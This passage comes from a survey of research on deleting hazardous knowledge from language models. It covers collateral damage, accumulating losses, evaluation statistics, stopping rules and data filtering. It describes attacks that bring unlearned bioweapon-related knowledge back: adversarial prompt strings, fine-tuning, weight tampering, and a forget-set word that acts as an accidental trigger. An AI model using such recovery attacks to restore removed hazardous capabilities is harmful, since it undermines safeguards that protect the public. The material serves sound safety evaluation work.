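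Layered unlearning avoids this by keeping every earlier fold in the forget set of the later stages. Accuracy on fold A dropped in the first stage and stayed low through the other two. Any loop can include the same precaution by deleting and testing the old targets again in every round, along with the new ones. The forget set then grows each round, which adds to the computation needed and to the damage that builds up in the rest of the model.

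## What else does the model lose?

Deleting hazardous knowledge also damages harmless knowledge, because dangerous and ordinary science share facts, vocabulary and parts of the network. Editing only a few weights doesn't prevent this. Belieni, Erthal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* that every input passes through the whole network, so a change made for one subject can alter the answers on another.

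Researchers usually look for this damage with a broad test such as MMLU and report the average score, which can hide a severe local loss. Suppose that 2% of the questions concern virology and that deletion cuts the model's accuracy on them from 80% to 30%, leaving everything else unchanged. The average falls by

$$0.02 \times (80 - 30) = 1 \text{ point}$$

RMU lowered Zephyr-7B's average score on general knowledge by one point. A drop that size could mean a slight loss in every subject or a collapse in one small subject, and the average alone doesn't show which.

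### Looking for holes

*Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* searched for such collapses directly. It defines a knowledge hole as a sensible question that the original model answers well but the unlearned model answers badly, even though the answer is not in the forget set.

A language model picked keywords from each forget text and wrote a harmless question about each keyword, to produce questions near the deleted subject. For example, a text about making a pipe bomb led to a question about what plumbers use pipes for. The researchers had the questions written without looking at how any unlearned model answered them.

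For questions further away, they trained Llama 2 7B by reinforcement learning to find whatever the unlearned model couldn't answer. Another model judged each question $q$ and reply $r$, and gave the reward

$$J(q,r) = \mathbb{1}_{q\text{ valid}}\Big(10 \cdot \mathbb{1}_{r\text{ gibberish}} + \big(1 - \mathbb{1}_{r\text{ gibberish}}\big)\,c(q,r)\Big)$$

Each $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise, and $c(q,r)$ runs from 0 to 9, with higher values for worse replies. An invalid question therefore scored 0, and a valid one that produced gibberish scored 10. Extra terms rewarded variety. The researchers kept the questions that scored 10 and removed near-duplicates.

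They tested four methods. RMU had deleted biology from Zephyr-7B. The other three had deleted 50 harmful exchanges, on subjects such as drugs and weapons, from Mistral-7B-Instruct. These three were LLMU, GAKL (gradient ascent with a term that keeps other predictions close to the original model's) and NPOGD (NPO with ordinary training on the retain set). A reply failed if it got the lowest grade, 1 out of 10, which usually meant it was incomplete or gibberish. The last two columns give the scores before and after deletion.

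| Method | Near questions failed (%) | Far questions failed (%) | General knowledge (%) | Conversation (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMU | 38.5 | 89.4 | 53.5 to 51.2 | 6.70 to 5.08 |
| GAKL | 75.2 | 89.4 | 53.5 to 51.6 | 6.70 to 5.49 |
| NPOGD | 31.7 | 82.3 | 53.5 to 53.6 | 6.70 to 6.04 |
| RMU | 45.7 | 98.7 | 58.5 to 57.4 | 7.26 to 6.96 |

The original models failed none of the near questions and at most 1% of the far ones. When asked how to tell whether a mushroom is edible, Mistral after GAKL repeated the word "here". The RMU model produced gibberish when asked about the limits of the World Health Organization's influenza surveillance, or why laboratories use a standard protocol to inactivate viruses.

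The far column looks worse than it is because the researchers selected questions the model had already failed. The 98.7% measures how often those failures recur when someone asks again, not how often the model fails ordinary questions. RMU's "far" questions also stayed fairly close, within virology, vaccines and related fields, while the search found failures in cooking, folklore and entertainment for the other three methods.

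The near column is a fairer estimate of the damage, though it may be too low for RMU. The researchers began with 1,000 near questions about biology and kept only 105, because the rest were invalid or overlapped with the forget set. The forget set came from biomedical papers with a lot of harmless content. A student who asks one of the discarded questions might also get gibberish, but that would count as intended forgetting in the study.

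How the developer runs the deletion also greatly affects what else the model loses. For LLMU, GAKL and NPOGD, the main experiments trained only a small add-on module. When the researchers reran LLMU three times, training all of the model's weights at a much lower learning rate, an average of 24% of near questions and 61% of far ones failed. The conversation grade barely changed. Results on the near questions varied widely between runs, so one run is a poor basis for ranking the methods.

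The most useful result for a developer may be one from the paper's appendix, which follows LLMU during training. After 600 steps, the model still gave harmful replies to two of the 50 prompts in the forget set (4%) and failed 0.6% of the near questions. After 740 steps, it gave no harmful replies but failed 38.5% of the near questions, so nearly all the measured damage to neighbouring knowledge came while training removed the last two harmful replies. This is one method on one small forget set, but it suggests that insisting on a perfect score can badly damage knowledge the model should keep.

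Attempts to repair the damage went badly. Fine-tuning the LLMU model on the failed questions fixed the near ones, but harmful replies came back for 10% of the forget set with one training objective and 90% with another. The researchers then repeatedly added failed questions to the retain set, deleted again and searched again. Over three rounds, the share of near questions that failed went from 38.5% to 8.1%, then 65.2%, then 27.6%. The retain set included 100 of those near questions in every round, so the model could lose even knowledge that the training was supposed to protect. The search for far questions found about as many failures at the end as at the start.

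### One word in the wrong place

Other losses appear only when a harmless question contains a word from the forget set. Most tests can't detect these losses because their questions cover the deleted subject and the retained subjects separately. In *Position*, Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) looked at 72 unlearning papers from that year and found this separation in 82% of them.

In *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025) took ordinary MMLU questions and replaced one of the wrong answers with "SARS-CoV-2", a common term in WMDP's biology texts. This would usually make the question easier for a person, since a virus is an obviously wrong answer to most questions about law or history.

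They tried it on Zephyr-7B after nine kinds of unlearning. RMU lowered accuracy by 19% compared with the original model, and two variants of RMU lowered it by 21% and 30%. Six methods based on preference training, including NPO and SimNPO, lowered it by 28% to 58%. If the original model gets about 58% of these questions right, as it does on the unmodified test, the largest fall would reduce accuracy to about chance level.

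Dang and colleagues explain this as an accidental back door, triggered by a forget-set word whatever the question is about. Shone and Dunlap later reached a similar explanation by studying neurons. In RMU, a larger target signal made the model more fragile, but deletion at deeper layers needs a larger target signal to work.

Their remedy adds a little random noise to the signals the model must match on retain-set text, so that it learns to tolerate small disturbances. This recovered 34% of the lost accuracy for RMU, over 80% for its two variants, and between 19% and 91% for the preference methods. Scores on WMDP and the unmodified MMLU stayed about the same. The researchers say the remedy only makes the trigger less sensitive and doesn't erase any more knowledge.

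The inserted virus name is artificial, but a real question about school closures or airline finances could easily mention COVID-19. A developer who looked only at the average score on unmodified questions would miss the problem.

### Losses that add up

A loop can repeat all this damage in every round. *Robust Continual Unlearning against Knowledge Erosion and Forgetting Reversal* (Park, Shin and Woo, 2026) measured how the damage accumulates in image classifiers, which give each picture one label from a fixed list. One classifier recognised 100 kinds of object and another recognised 100 people's faces. The researchers deleted three labels in each of three rounds, starting each later round from the weights that the previous one had produced. The table gives the percentage of new pictures with retained labels that the classifier still got right.

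| Method | Objects, after one deletion | Objects, after three | Faces, after one deletion | Faces, after three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained from scratch | 76.6 | 77.2 | 96.7 | 96.7 |
| SAFER | 75.7 | 77.3 | 94.9 | 95.5 |
| SCRUB | 77.2 | 78.0 | 95.3 | 95.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 64.3 | 64.7 | 88.9 | 90.7 |
| Boundary Shrink | 63.2 | 51.7 | 85.2 | 40.7 |
| SSD | 68.5 | 37.9 | 85.5 | 2.0 |

SSD, which weakens the weights that matter most to the deleted pictures, seemed to do tolerable damage to the face classifier after one deletion but had destroyed it after three. Gradient ascent seems stable, but after three deletions its earlier ones had largely been reversed. Some of the decline may reflect poor settings, because the researchers tuned each method only for the first deletion. Retuning in every round might reduce the damage.

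SAFER is the researchers' own method. It keeps pictures with the same retained label close together in the network's internal signals, and keeps the groups apart. For a deleted picture $\mathbf{x}$ with true label $y$, it also pushes this margin below zero:

$$UM(\mathbf{x}) = \ell_y - \max_{k \ne y} \ell_k$$

Here $\ell_k$ is the classifier's score for label $k$, so a negative margin means some other label always scores higher. SAFER preserved the retained labels about as well as retraining did, and its accuracy on deleted labels stayed at or near zero. SCRUB preserved the retained labels equally well but deleted slightly less.

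SAFER did less well on a third task, where the classifier sorted faces into eight age groups and the researchers deleted 20 people at a time. After three rounds of deletion, the classifier put 79% of the earlier deleted people's pictures in the right age group, compared with 67% for a retrained model. Its accuracy on new faces fell from 68.9% to 67.5%. This task is difficult because a deleted person still belongs to an age group that the classifier has to recognise. Hazardous knowledge is more like this case than the first two, because the dangerous facts are scattered through subjects that the model should keep.

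These numbers shouldn't be applied to language models. A classifier chooses from a short list of answers, so a developer can push one below the others, but an explanation of a laboratory method has no such list. Park and colleagues could also use all the remaining training pictures as a retain set, whereas a language model's retain set is a tiny sample of what it has learned. The rankings of methods also transfer poorly. For example, the classifier lost almost nothing over three deletions with SCRUB, but in tests by Li and colleagues, a single deletion with SCRUB severely lowered Zephyr-7B's conversation grade.

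Damage from repeated deletions does accumulate in language models. *FIT to Forget* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-14B on 300 consecutive deletion requests. The texts were synthetic, and the "harmful" ones were things like rumours rather than hazardous science. With plain gradient ascent on Llama, one deletion did little damage, but accuracy on both deleted and retained texts had collapsed by the 25th. The table gives scores on general knowledge and school maths after all 300 deletions. The first row shows a model that never learned the deleted texts.

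| Method | Llama, general knowledge | Llama, maths | Qwen, general knowledge | Qwen, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never learned them | 66.0 | 58.8 | 80.0 | 84.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 24.4 | 0.0 | 45.3 | 0.0 |
| Gradient ascent, retain term | 62.2 | 47.1 | 72.4 | 69.3 |
| NPO | 58.4 | 50.8 | 72.1 | 57.9 |
| ALKN | 62.2 | 57.1 | 77.4 | 74.7 |
| FIT | 65.6 | 57.0 | 79.2 | 74.3 |

Xu and colleagues blame much of the decline on overlap between requests. Each deletion lowers the probability of the words it shares with earlier ones, until the model can barely use them. Their method, FIT, skips passages that repeat earlier requests, chooses a gentler deletion for texts the model relies on heavily, and updates only the most relevant quarter of the layers. FIT clearly helps, but Qwen still lost over ten points in maths with it. Its general-knowledge score fell by less than one point, so most of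 the damage was again not visible in the broad average.

Three hundred deletions remove more than one does, so some extra loss is expected. *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* (2025), which introduced ALKN, isolated the effect of making deletions in sequence by comparing them with the same deletions made independently, matched for how much the model forgot. The successive deletions damaged the model's other abilities more, and the gap grew with each task. An earlier deletion often removes part of the next target too, so unlearning that target at the same strength deletes too much.

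*SoK* (2025), a survey of the field, reports that the loss per deletion is often well over 3%. If each deletion took 3% of what remained, 20 deletions would leave about 54%. The better methods in the table lost far less, so the rate varies, and the size of each deletion must matter a great deal. The survey also mentions a way to avoid this compounding loss, which is to delete the whole accumulated forget set at once each time.

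Belieni and colleagues offer another for developers who have to continue from the latest weights. Their method records the main directions of each layer's input signals on earlier forget sets. If $P_{k-1}$ is the projection onto those directions and $G_k$ is the update that round $k$ would make to a layer, the method applies

$$\tilde{G}_k = G_k\,(I - P_{k-1})$$

instead. The layer then responds to the recorded signals exactly as before, so a new round neither deletes the old targets further nor restores them. They report that this preserved more of the model's abilities without weakening the deletion, in tests on invented authors and real celebrities. The protection doesn't extend to paraphrases whose signals lie outside the recorded directions, and each round leaves fewer directions in which later updates can move.

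### Who can live with the loss?

People who develop vaccines, monitor outbreaks or defend computer networks need some of the same knowledge as an attacker. A model that can't discuss influenza surveillance or virus inactivation has lost knowledge that is central to some of their work. A one-point drop in a model's average score on general tests greatly understates this loss, because it mostly affects the people trying to prevent the harm.

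Developers can reply that these specialists don't have to use the public version. A company could keep the full model on its own servers and give vetted users access to it, or supply the sensitive knowledge as a separable module. It could then delete more from the public version than it would if everyone had to use the same model. This seems a good solution for a large vaccine laboratory, but a worse one for a student or a small clinic that would struggle to pass the vetting. Someone could also steal the full model or misuse their access to it.

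Vetting also helps only people who know they need it. Someone who asks whether a mushroom is edible has no reason to apply for a biosecurity licence. If the losses stay within virology, as RMU's mostly seem to when no forget-set word appears, vetted access could make up for many of them. It can do little about the gaps in knowledge of cooking and folklore that the gradient-based methods left.

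## How is success judged, and when should the loop stop?

Researchers judge deletions by at least five standards, and a model can pass one while failing another.

| Standard | What a pass shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Score at chance | The model doesn't pick the right answers when asked plainly | Knowledge that another way of asking brings out |
| Failure of all known attacks | Those attacks don't work at the strength tried | Attacks that nobody has tried |
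| No return of held-out facts | Retraining on some deleted facts doesn't bring back others | Facts that the model blocks one by one, and skills |
| Behaviour like a model that never saw the data | The forget set no longer affects what the model does | The same knowledge learned from other texts |
| Recovery as costly as learning afresh | An attacker gains nothing by starting from this model | Barriers that slow down any training |

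Deeb and Roger say the right measure depends on the threat. Asking the model plain questions shows how often ordinary users would come across the knowledge. Relearning time matters when an attacker has the deleted material but little computing power. For attackers who lack the deleted information and hope to get it from the model, they recommend testing with held-out facts.

### A score at chance

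A model that guesses on $n$ four-option questions scores 25% on average, and about 95% of the time its score falls within

$$25\% \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.25 \times 0.75}{n}}$$

For WMDP's 1,273 biology questions, the margin of error is 2.4 points, so guessing would usually produce a score between 22.6% and 27.4%. For 157 questions, the size of Deeb and Roger's held-out sets, the margin is 6.8 points.

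A model that scores in this range may still know some of the answers. If it knows a share $k$ of them and guesses the rest, its expected score is $k + (1-k)/4$. Knowing 40 of the 1,273 answers would raise the expected score only to 27.4%, and the average would not show whether those 40 were the ones an attacker needed most.

A score well below 25% is no better than a score at chance. The model may always give the same letter, one that is seldom right, or it may recognise the right answer and avoid it, which requires knowing it.

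### No success in 300 attempts

Suppose testers make 300 independent attempts to extract a fact and all of them fail. If each attempt had a probability $p$ of success, 300 failures in a row would have probability $(1-p)^{300}$. That drops to 5% when $p$ is about 1%, so the testers can be 95% confident that the success rate is below about 1%. In general, if all $n$ attempts fail, the 95% upper limit on the success rate is roughly $3/n$.

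A rate of 1% is still high if the attacker can keep trying. The probability of at least one success in 100 attempts is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$$

The limit also covers only attempts of the kind the testers made. Three hundred failed role plays are little evidence of how an automated search would do, and 300 rewordings of one cover story are far from independent. The result also depends on how testers collect replies. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) includes random sampling among its recovery tests. Another of its tests repeats the key words of the question, on the theory that unlearning mostly makes the model attend less to them.

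Validating an automated judge requires the same statistical care. Gupta and colleagues checked ten replies by hand and agreed with the judge on seven. Even if those ten had been a random sample, the true agreement rate could be anywhere from about 35% to 93%.

### How much came back?

Retraining results are easier to compare as a share of what the model originally knew. With scores in percent and four options per question,

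$$\text{Recovery} = \frac{\text{score after retraining} - 25}{\text{original score} - 25}$$

If a model scored 64% originally and 58% after retraining, and guessing would score 25%, it has recovered 33 of the 39 points above chance, or 85%. Dividing the raw scores would give 91%. That method would also give 39% for a model that had lost all the knowledge and was only guessing.

Papers use "recovery" for different quantities. Deeb and Roger use a ratio of raw scores. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) measures from the unlearned model's starting point, so that 0 means no recovery and 1 means full recovery. Qian and colleagues divide one unlearned model's gain by another's, so a rate of 50% can still be a large gain if the other model gained a lot. They count starting scores below 25% as 25%, because a model that climbs from 15% to 25% has only reached the level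 of random guessing.

By the formula above, the RMU model that Xiao and colleagues tested recovered 91% of its cybersecurity knowledge and 64% of its biology knowledge. Their best combination recovered 20% and 4%, respectively. The 4% figure is encouraging but imprecise. Even with 157 questions, the margin of error around chance is 17 points of recovery, so the test couldn't distinguish 4% from zero or from 15%.

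### Comparison with a model that never knew

Retraining without the forget set, which Shankar and colleagues call the gold standard, is the wrong standard for hazardous knowledge if the forget set is only a sample. Suppose the forget set holds 500 papers on a pathogen and thousands more remain in the training data. A model retrained without the 500 would learn much the same material from the rest, so an unlearned model that matched it perfectly would still be dangerous. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) therefore separates untraining, which removes the influence of particular examples, from unlearning, which should leave the model no better at the subject than one that never trained on any example of it.

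*Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) reports that an unlearned model can match a retrained model's output without matching it internally. The comparison also needs several retrained models, because randomness in training gives each run different weights.

Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, measured how much a deletion changes the model's sensitivity to its weights on different kinds of text. On Llama-3.1-8B, three of their 12 methods changed it by less than 0.1% on hazardous text, which suggests that they did almost nothing. RMU changed it by 7.1% on hazardous text, 6.0% on harmless text from the same fields and 0.2% on general text. The 6.0% figure has an uncertainty of 1.2 points, so it's unclear whether RMU affected hazardous text more than harmless text from the same fields. Ataee and Triantafillou caution that a large change doesn't prove that the knowledge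 was removed.

An outsider has even less evidence to judge by. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) points out that even retraining from scratch can't demonstrate deletion to an external observer. A regulator can't tell from a model's weights which texts the developer left out of training, so the developer has to provide other evidence.

A model that never learned the facts also provides a baseline for relearning speed. If the unlearned model needs far fewer examples than this control to reach the same score, it probably still stores the facts. If it needs about as many, an attacker has no head start. If it needs more, something is probably slowing the training, and the model could still store the facts.

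*UNO* (2025) made this comparison for image generators, retraining each on 20 examples of what it had forgotten. Every unlearned model produced fewer of the forgotten images than the control did when the images were handwritten digits, but more when they were celebrity faces. Each figure comes from a single run, but the reversal shows why a result from one dataset shouldn't be assumed to hold for another.

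The comparison also depends on the training settings. In *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (2025), retraining at a tenth of the usual learning rate barely changed any model's WMDP biology score. Testers should therefore tune the settings separately for the unlearned model and the control, looking for those that succeed with the fewest resources.

### When the test supplies the answer

Most of the evidence so far suggests that unlearning is shallow. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* that the tests behind this evidence can overstate failure as well as understate it.

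Their first example, on retraining, uses Phi-1.5, a small model that came out before TOFU and so can't have known anything about TOFU's invented authors. The researchers trained it on 100, 200 or 500 multiple-choice questions about some of these authors, and its accuracy on questions about the others rose substantially. It had no facts to recover, so it must have picked up patterns in how the questions and answers were written. An unlearned model would benefit from the same patterns, and a tester could mistake the improvement for returning knowledge.

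The remedy is to retrain a control in the same way and use its score instead of 25 in the recovery formula. Deeb and Roger's control for invented birthdays reached 31.2%, though this may be partly luck because it was their best result. Using 31.2 would lower the 85% recovery in the earlier example to 82%. The correction is small in that example, but it would be large for a model that recovered to 33%.

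Adversarial prompts can also carry information. Łucki and colleagues had found a string of 100 tokens that raised an unlearned model's biology score to nearly 55%. Feng and colleagues compared the information needed to specify that many answers with the most that such a string could hold, given a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens:

$$1{,}300 \times \log_2 4 \times 0.55 \approx 1{,}430 \text{ bits}, \qquad 100 \times \log_2 32{,}000 \approx 1{,}500 \text{ bits}$$

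The string was long enough to contain the answers, but that doesn't show that it did. The search for it used fewer than ten questions, whose answers amount to under 20 bits, and there was no obvious way for the other answers to get into the string.

Feng and colleagues then trained a copy of Llama-3.2-1B until it had memorised the biology test, and used the copy to develop a string on seven questions. The string raised the unmodified model's score from 39.9% to 53.8%. They take this as evidence that a prompt can inject knowledge. The result is suggestive, but the string may instead have drawn out knowledge that the unmodified model already had and its first score didn't reflect. Testing a second string, developed on a copy that hadn't memorised the test, would help to separate the two explanations.

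Their most useful result is that an unlearned model's score depended on how its answers were read. With one adversarial string, the model scored 53.9% when the researchers looked at which letter it ranked highest, but only 26.3% when they checked the text it produced. They conclude that the attack may have improved its handling of multiple-choice questions more than its access to biology knowledge. However, 26.3% is close to chance (25%) only if the model was choosing among four options. If it wrote its answers freely, guessing would almost never succeed, and 26.3% would be a serious leak.

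The test format can also hide knowledge, as Shone and Dunlap found when they removed the answer letters. Format affects retraining too. Feng and colleagues found that models usually recovered deleted knowledge after fewer examples when the retraining data had the same format as the deletion data, so a failed attempt to recover knowledge using one format is weak evidence that it is gone.

They recommend that testers state how much information an attack may supply and report results in several formats. They also suggest measuring memorisation by the length of the shortest prompt that makes a model reproduce a text. If a prompt much shorter than the text is enough, the model has almost certainly stored the text, but failure to find such a prompt is only weak evidence that it has not.

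This critique weakens some of the evidence against unlearning but does not show that unlearning works. It is weaker against held-out tests with a proper control, or against the finding that training on ten harmless examples recovered most of the performance on a 1,273-question test.

### Facts the model is allowed to keep

A test can also fail a model for knowing something it was supposed to keep. Jiang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *From Chaos to Clarity*, found this problem in MUSE, a benchmark for deleting news articles and books. Their system, LUCID, builds a new test in three steps:

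1. Software extracts facts from the forget set and the retain set. It stores each one as two things and a relation, such as "Harry Potter, attends, Hogwarts School".
2. It drops every fact that appears in both sets.
3. A language model writes about four questions on each remaining fact, using the fact and the passage it came from.

The second step removed the shared facts, which made up 32% of the facts in the news forget set and 34% of those in the books set. Without this step, the test would have counted a correct answer about any of them as a failure. For news, the step cut the number of apparent failures by 71% to 73% on a strict measure of wording, but it also cut the number of questions from 126,224 to 69,609. For the model unlearned by task-vector subtraction, the share of questions counted as failures fell from 14.4% to 7.0%, so the shared facts had roughly doubled its apparent failure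 rate.

MUSE has only 100 questions for each collection, and Jiang and colleagues estimate that these cover at most 0.8% of the facts in the news and 7.1% of those in the books. They report that LUCID found 142 times as many remembered facts in the original news model as MUSE did, mostly because it asked roughly 700 times as many questions. The model answered 6.7% of LUCID's questions correctly, compared with 33% of MUSE's.

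A larger test is better at finding rare leaks. After one NPO deletion from the books, MUSE found no failures by the wording measure, while LUCID found 1,435 among 111,855 questions, or 1.3%. These results are consistent, because 100 attempts that extract nothing only show that the leak rate is probably below 3%.

LUCID has its own weaknesses. A manual check found that only 76% of the extracted news facts and 61% of the book facts were accurate. The software also counts a fact as shared only if its two records match exactly, so it must miss many paraphrases.

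LUCID can find information that appears in both sets, but applying it to hazardous knowledge would also require an expert to decide which set is wrong. If a basic fact about viruses appears in both, the developer should drop it from the test, since counting it as a failure would push the next round to delete harmless science. If a dangerous protocol appears in both, it should not be in the retain set.

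### Tampering as a stress test

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested language models, including those that the public can only prompt, with stronger attacks than the models are expected to face. They altered the weights or internal signals of unlearned models and checked whether this exposed weaknesses that people might later find through prompts.

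They unlearned biology from Llama-3-8B-Instruct with eight methods, saved eight versions from each, and added one released TAR model, for 65 models in all. Each faced five kinds of prompt attack and six kinds of tampering. To rank the methods before any attack, they used

$$S = \frac{(W_0 - W_1) - (U_0 - U_1)}{W_0 - 0.25}$$

where $W_0$ and $W_1$ are the WMDP biology scores before and after deletion, as fractions, and $U_0$ and $U_1$ are averages of general ability, with half the weight on conversation. A perfect deletion scores 1 and the original model scores 0. The table shows the best version from each method. The last column applies the recovery formula to the strongest tampering attack, taking the original score of 70% as the starting point.

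| Method | Unlearning score | After deletion (%) | Best prompt attack (%) | Best tampering attack (%) | Recovered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 0.96 | 26 | 28 | 66 | 91 |
| ELM | 0.95 | 24 | 38 | 71 | 102 |
| PB&J | 0.85 | 31 | 32 | 64 | 87 |
| RMU | 0.84 | 26 | 34 | 57 | 71 |
| RepNoise | 0.78 | 29 | 30 | 65 | 89 |
| RMU with internal attacker | 0.73 | 32 | 39 | 64 | 87 |
| GradDiff | 0.17 | 25 | 27 | 67 | 93 |
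| TAR | 0.09 | 28 | 29 | 36 | 24 |

After fine-tuning, models treated with the two methods that had the best unlearning scores regained nearly all the knowledge they had lost. TAR held up much better, but it left the model barely able to hold a conversation, with a conversation grade that fell from 7.8 to 1.2 out of 10. A developer who looked only at the unlearning score would have picked RR, which resisted prompts well but failed under fine-tuning. Some of the fine-tuning used biology papers from the forget set, which could have taught the model a little, but no attack used more than 128 examples or 16 training steps.

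For 64 of the 65 models, the stronger of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much knowledge as the best prompt attack. Fine-tuning is therefore a useful, cautious test even for a closed model, because if it can't bring the knowledge back, prompts probably can't either.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, then supplied a private prompt attack, and only its own researchers on the team knew how it worked. Fine-tuning matched or beat this attack on 60 of the 65 models. The cautious estimate still worked fairly well, but it was too low for five models, compared with one when the whole team knew the attacks. All 65 models came from the same original, and most were successive versions from the same training runs, so the failure rate could differ considerably for other models.

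### Keeping a final test out of the loop

Developers can't certify a model with an attack they used to improve it. One reason is that choosing the version with the lowest score favors versions that scored low by luck. Suppose a developer tries 20 versions of a deletion, each of which would score 30% on an unlimited number of questions. On a test of 157 questions, luck moves each score by a few points. If the errors are independent, the lowest of the 20 scores will be around 23%, which looks like complete success. On 1,273 questions it would be nearer 28%, so a larger test reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

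The other reason is that each round changes the model in response to the attacks in the test, so the deletion may block those attacks but not others. Layered RMU, for example, resisted retraining on multiple-choice questions much better than it resisted retraining on ordinary text.

Reserving a few prompts from the same attack won't solve this. Che and colleagues found that three underlying patterns accounted for 89% of the variation in how well their 11 attacks worked, so similar attacks mostly repeat the same test. A developer could separate the final test as follows:

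1. Before the first round, divide the questions by the facts they test and the attacks by family. Reserve whole families, such as one type of fine-tuning or all attacks that take several messages.
2. Give the reserved material to testers outside the development team, and let them add attacks of their own that the team never sees.
3. Write down the pass mark, the number of attempts, the retraining settings and the control model.
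4. Run the final test once, on the exact model intended for release.
5. If the model fails, move the attacks that worked into the development set and have the testers prepare new ones.

The fifth step is expensive, but repeating a final test until a model passes makes the result unreliable. If a test wrongly passes an unsafe model 5% of the time, ten independent tries give that model about a 40% chance of passing at least once.

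### Stopping rules

Where an attacker can only send questions, the developer can accept suppression. The number of test attempts should follow from how many the company will allow before it blocks an account. If it allows $N$ attempts and accepts a probability $q$ that one of them succeeds, the testers need roughly

$$n \approx \frac{3N}{q}$$

attempts without a success. For 100 attempts and a 5% risk, that means about 6,000, spread across every family of attack the company expects. The loop can stop when outside testers reach that number and the damage to harmless knowledge stays within its limit. An attacker with many accounts raises $N$, so the company has to count those too.

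If customers can fine-tune the model through an interface, the testers should also fine-tune it at every setting the company permits, with harmful examples mixed into the data. The loop can stop if held-out facts return no more than they do in the control. If they return only at high learning rates, the company can forbid those rates instead of running another round. The company can also repeat the deletion after each customer fine-tunes the model, and test the result before deploying it.

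For open weights, the developer needs evidence that the knowledge has been removed. The comparison is with a control, a similar model never trained on the subject. Accuracy on held-out facts should stay at the control's level across a wide range of learning rates, training methods and question formats, and recovering the knowledge should take about as much training as teaching it to the control. An attacker who has the material can still teach it to a model that meets this standard. Release is reasonable only if the remaining danger is no greater than that of giving the attacker the control.

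The developer also needs rules for giving up. One is a limit on how much harmless knowledge the model may lose. This loss should be measured with harmless questions close to the deleted subject, because Diamant and colleagues warn that general tests can miss severe damage there. In one run of the knowledge-holes study, insisting on a perfect score caused most of that damage, so a developer who can't reach the pass mark within the limit should not simply unlearn more aggressively.

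A lack of progress is another sign that the loop should stop. On 1,273 questions, a difference of less than about 4 points between two rounds could be noise. If two rounds in a row improve the score against unseen attacks by less than that, a third with the same method probably won't help. Another round also won't help if each final test reveals a new way to extract the same facts, because the deletion is then only blocking particular ways of extracting knowledge the model still has.

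The loop is also the wrong tool when the danger comes from combining harmless facts, a problem raised by Barez and colleagues, because a developer can't put all of basic chemistry in the forget set. A developer who gives up on deletion can still protect a closed model with filters, limits on use and vetted access. The developer can't enforce any of these once people have downloaded an open-weight model, so it should withhold the weights or train a model without the knowledge from the start.

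## Is it better to keep the knowledge out, or separate, from the start?

If a model never learned a dangerous fact, an attacker has nothing to recover and must teach it the fact instead. To aim for this, developers can either filter hazardous texts out of the training data or train on those texts so that the knowledge collects in one part of the network, which they then remove. Both approaches require decisions before training starts.

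### Filtering the training data

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens. The models differed only in how the researchers had filtered their data for hazardous biology. The full filter works like this:

1. A language model reads the 24,453 papers in WMDP's biology forget set and lists their key terms, such as "pathogen". This gives about 6,000 terms.
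2. Software searches every training document for these terms. About 92% of documents contain fewer than two of them and stay in the training data.
3. A small classifier, trained on 198,184 labelled documents, reads the rest and estimates how likely each one is to contain hazardous biology.
4. The developer removes every document above a threshold. Here it was about 1%, so doubtful documents went too.
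5. The developer trains the model on what remains.

A cruder version skips the classifier and removes everything the word search flags. Even the full filter added less than 1% to the training computation.

Measuring the result was harder than expected, because always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions. The researchers therefore dropped questions that three other models had guessed correctly from the options alone. In a second test, they hid the options and compared the probabilities the model gave to each answer's text. Random guessing would score 25% on either test.

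| Filter | Biology, options shown | Biology, options hidden | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 |
| Word search only | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 |
| Word search, with the classifier added for the last 50 billion tokens | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 |
| Word search and classifier throughout | 35.3 | 25.7 | 43.9 |

The filtered models scored at about chance when the options were hidden. When the options were shown, even the best of them kept half of the unfiltered model's margin above chance. Some of the remaining margin may come from skill at multiple-choice tests, which the researchers' screening could not entirely rule out. If so, a model that knows no hazardous biology can still score above 25%, and an unlearned model's drop to exactly 25% may reflect interference rather than a lack of knowledge.

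The researchers then retrained the models on WMDP's forget-set papers for 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens. This teaches the subject afresh, so some improvement was inevitable. EleutherAI, the non-profit research group that led the study, reports in its blog post *Deep Ignorance* that the filtered models still scored noticeably below the unfiltered one at the end. By comparison, an unfiltered model treated with circuit breaking (called RR in earlier sections) returned to its original level after a small amount of retraining.

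Retraining on Wikipedia articles also undid circuit breaking, but it left the filtered models' biology scores unchanged. Filtering therefore has a clear advantage over unlearning when people adapt a model for harmless purposes.

Anthropic's filtering experiment had a weaker effect. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) compared six ways to detect text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They chose a small fine-tuned classifier because the most accurate detector, a prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was too expensive to run on all the training data.

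Filtering lowered the model's WMDP score from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant loss on harmless tests. The 33% reduction reported in the post is the drop in the score's margin above chance, so two-thirds of that margin remained. The unfiltered model also had little hazardous knowledge, so the experiment is weak evidence of how well the filter would work on a more capable model.

Another of their results shows how hard it is to choose a filter in advance. When they added Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a second check on the small classifier, the model trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on the hazardous questions than the one trained on unfiltered data. The researchers had measured the filters' accuracy on documents written by a language model, and they suspect that real training documents were too different for that accuracy to hold.

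### Filtering viruses out of protein models

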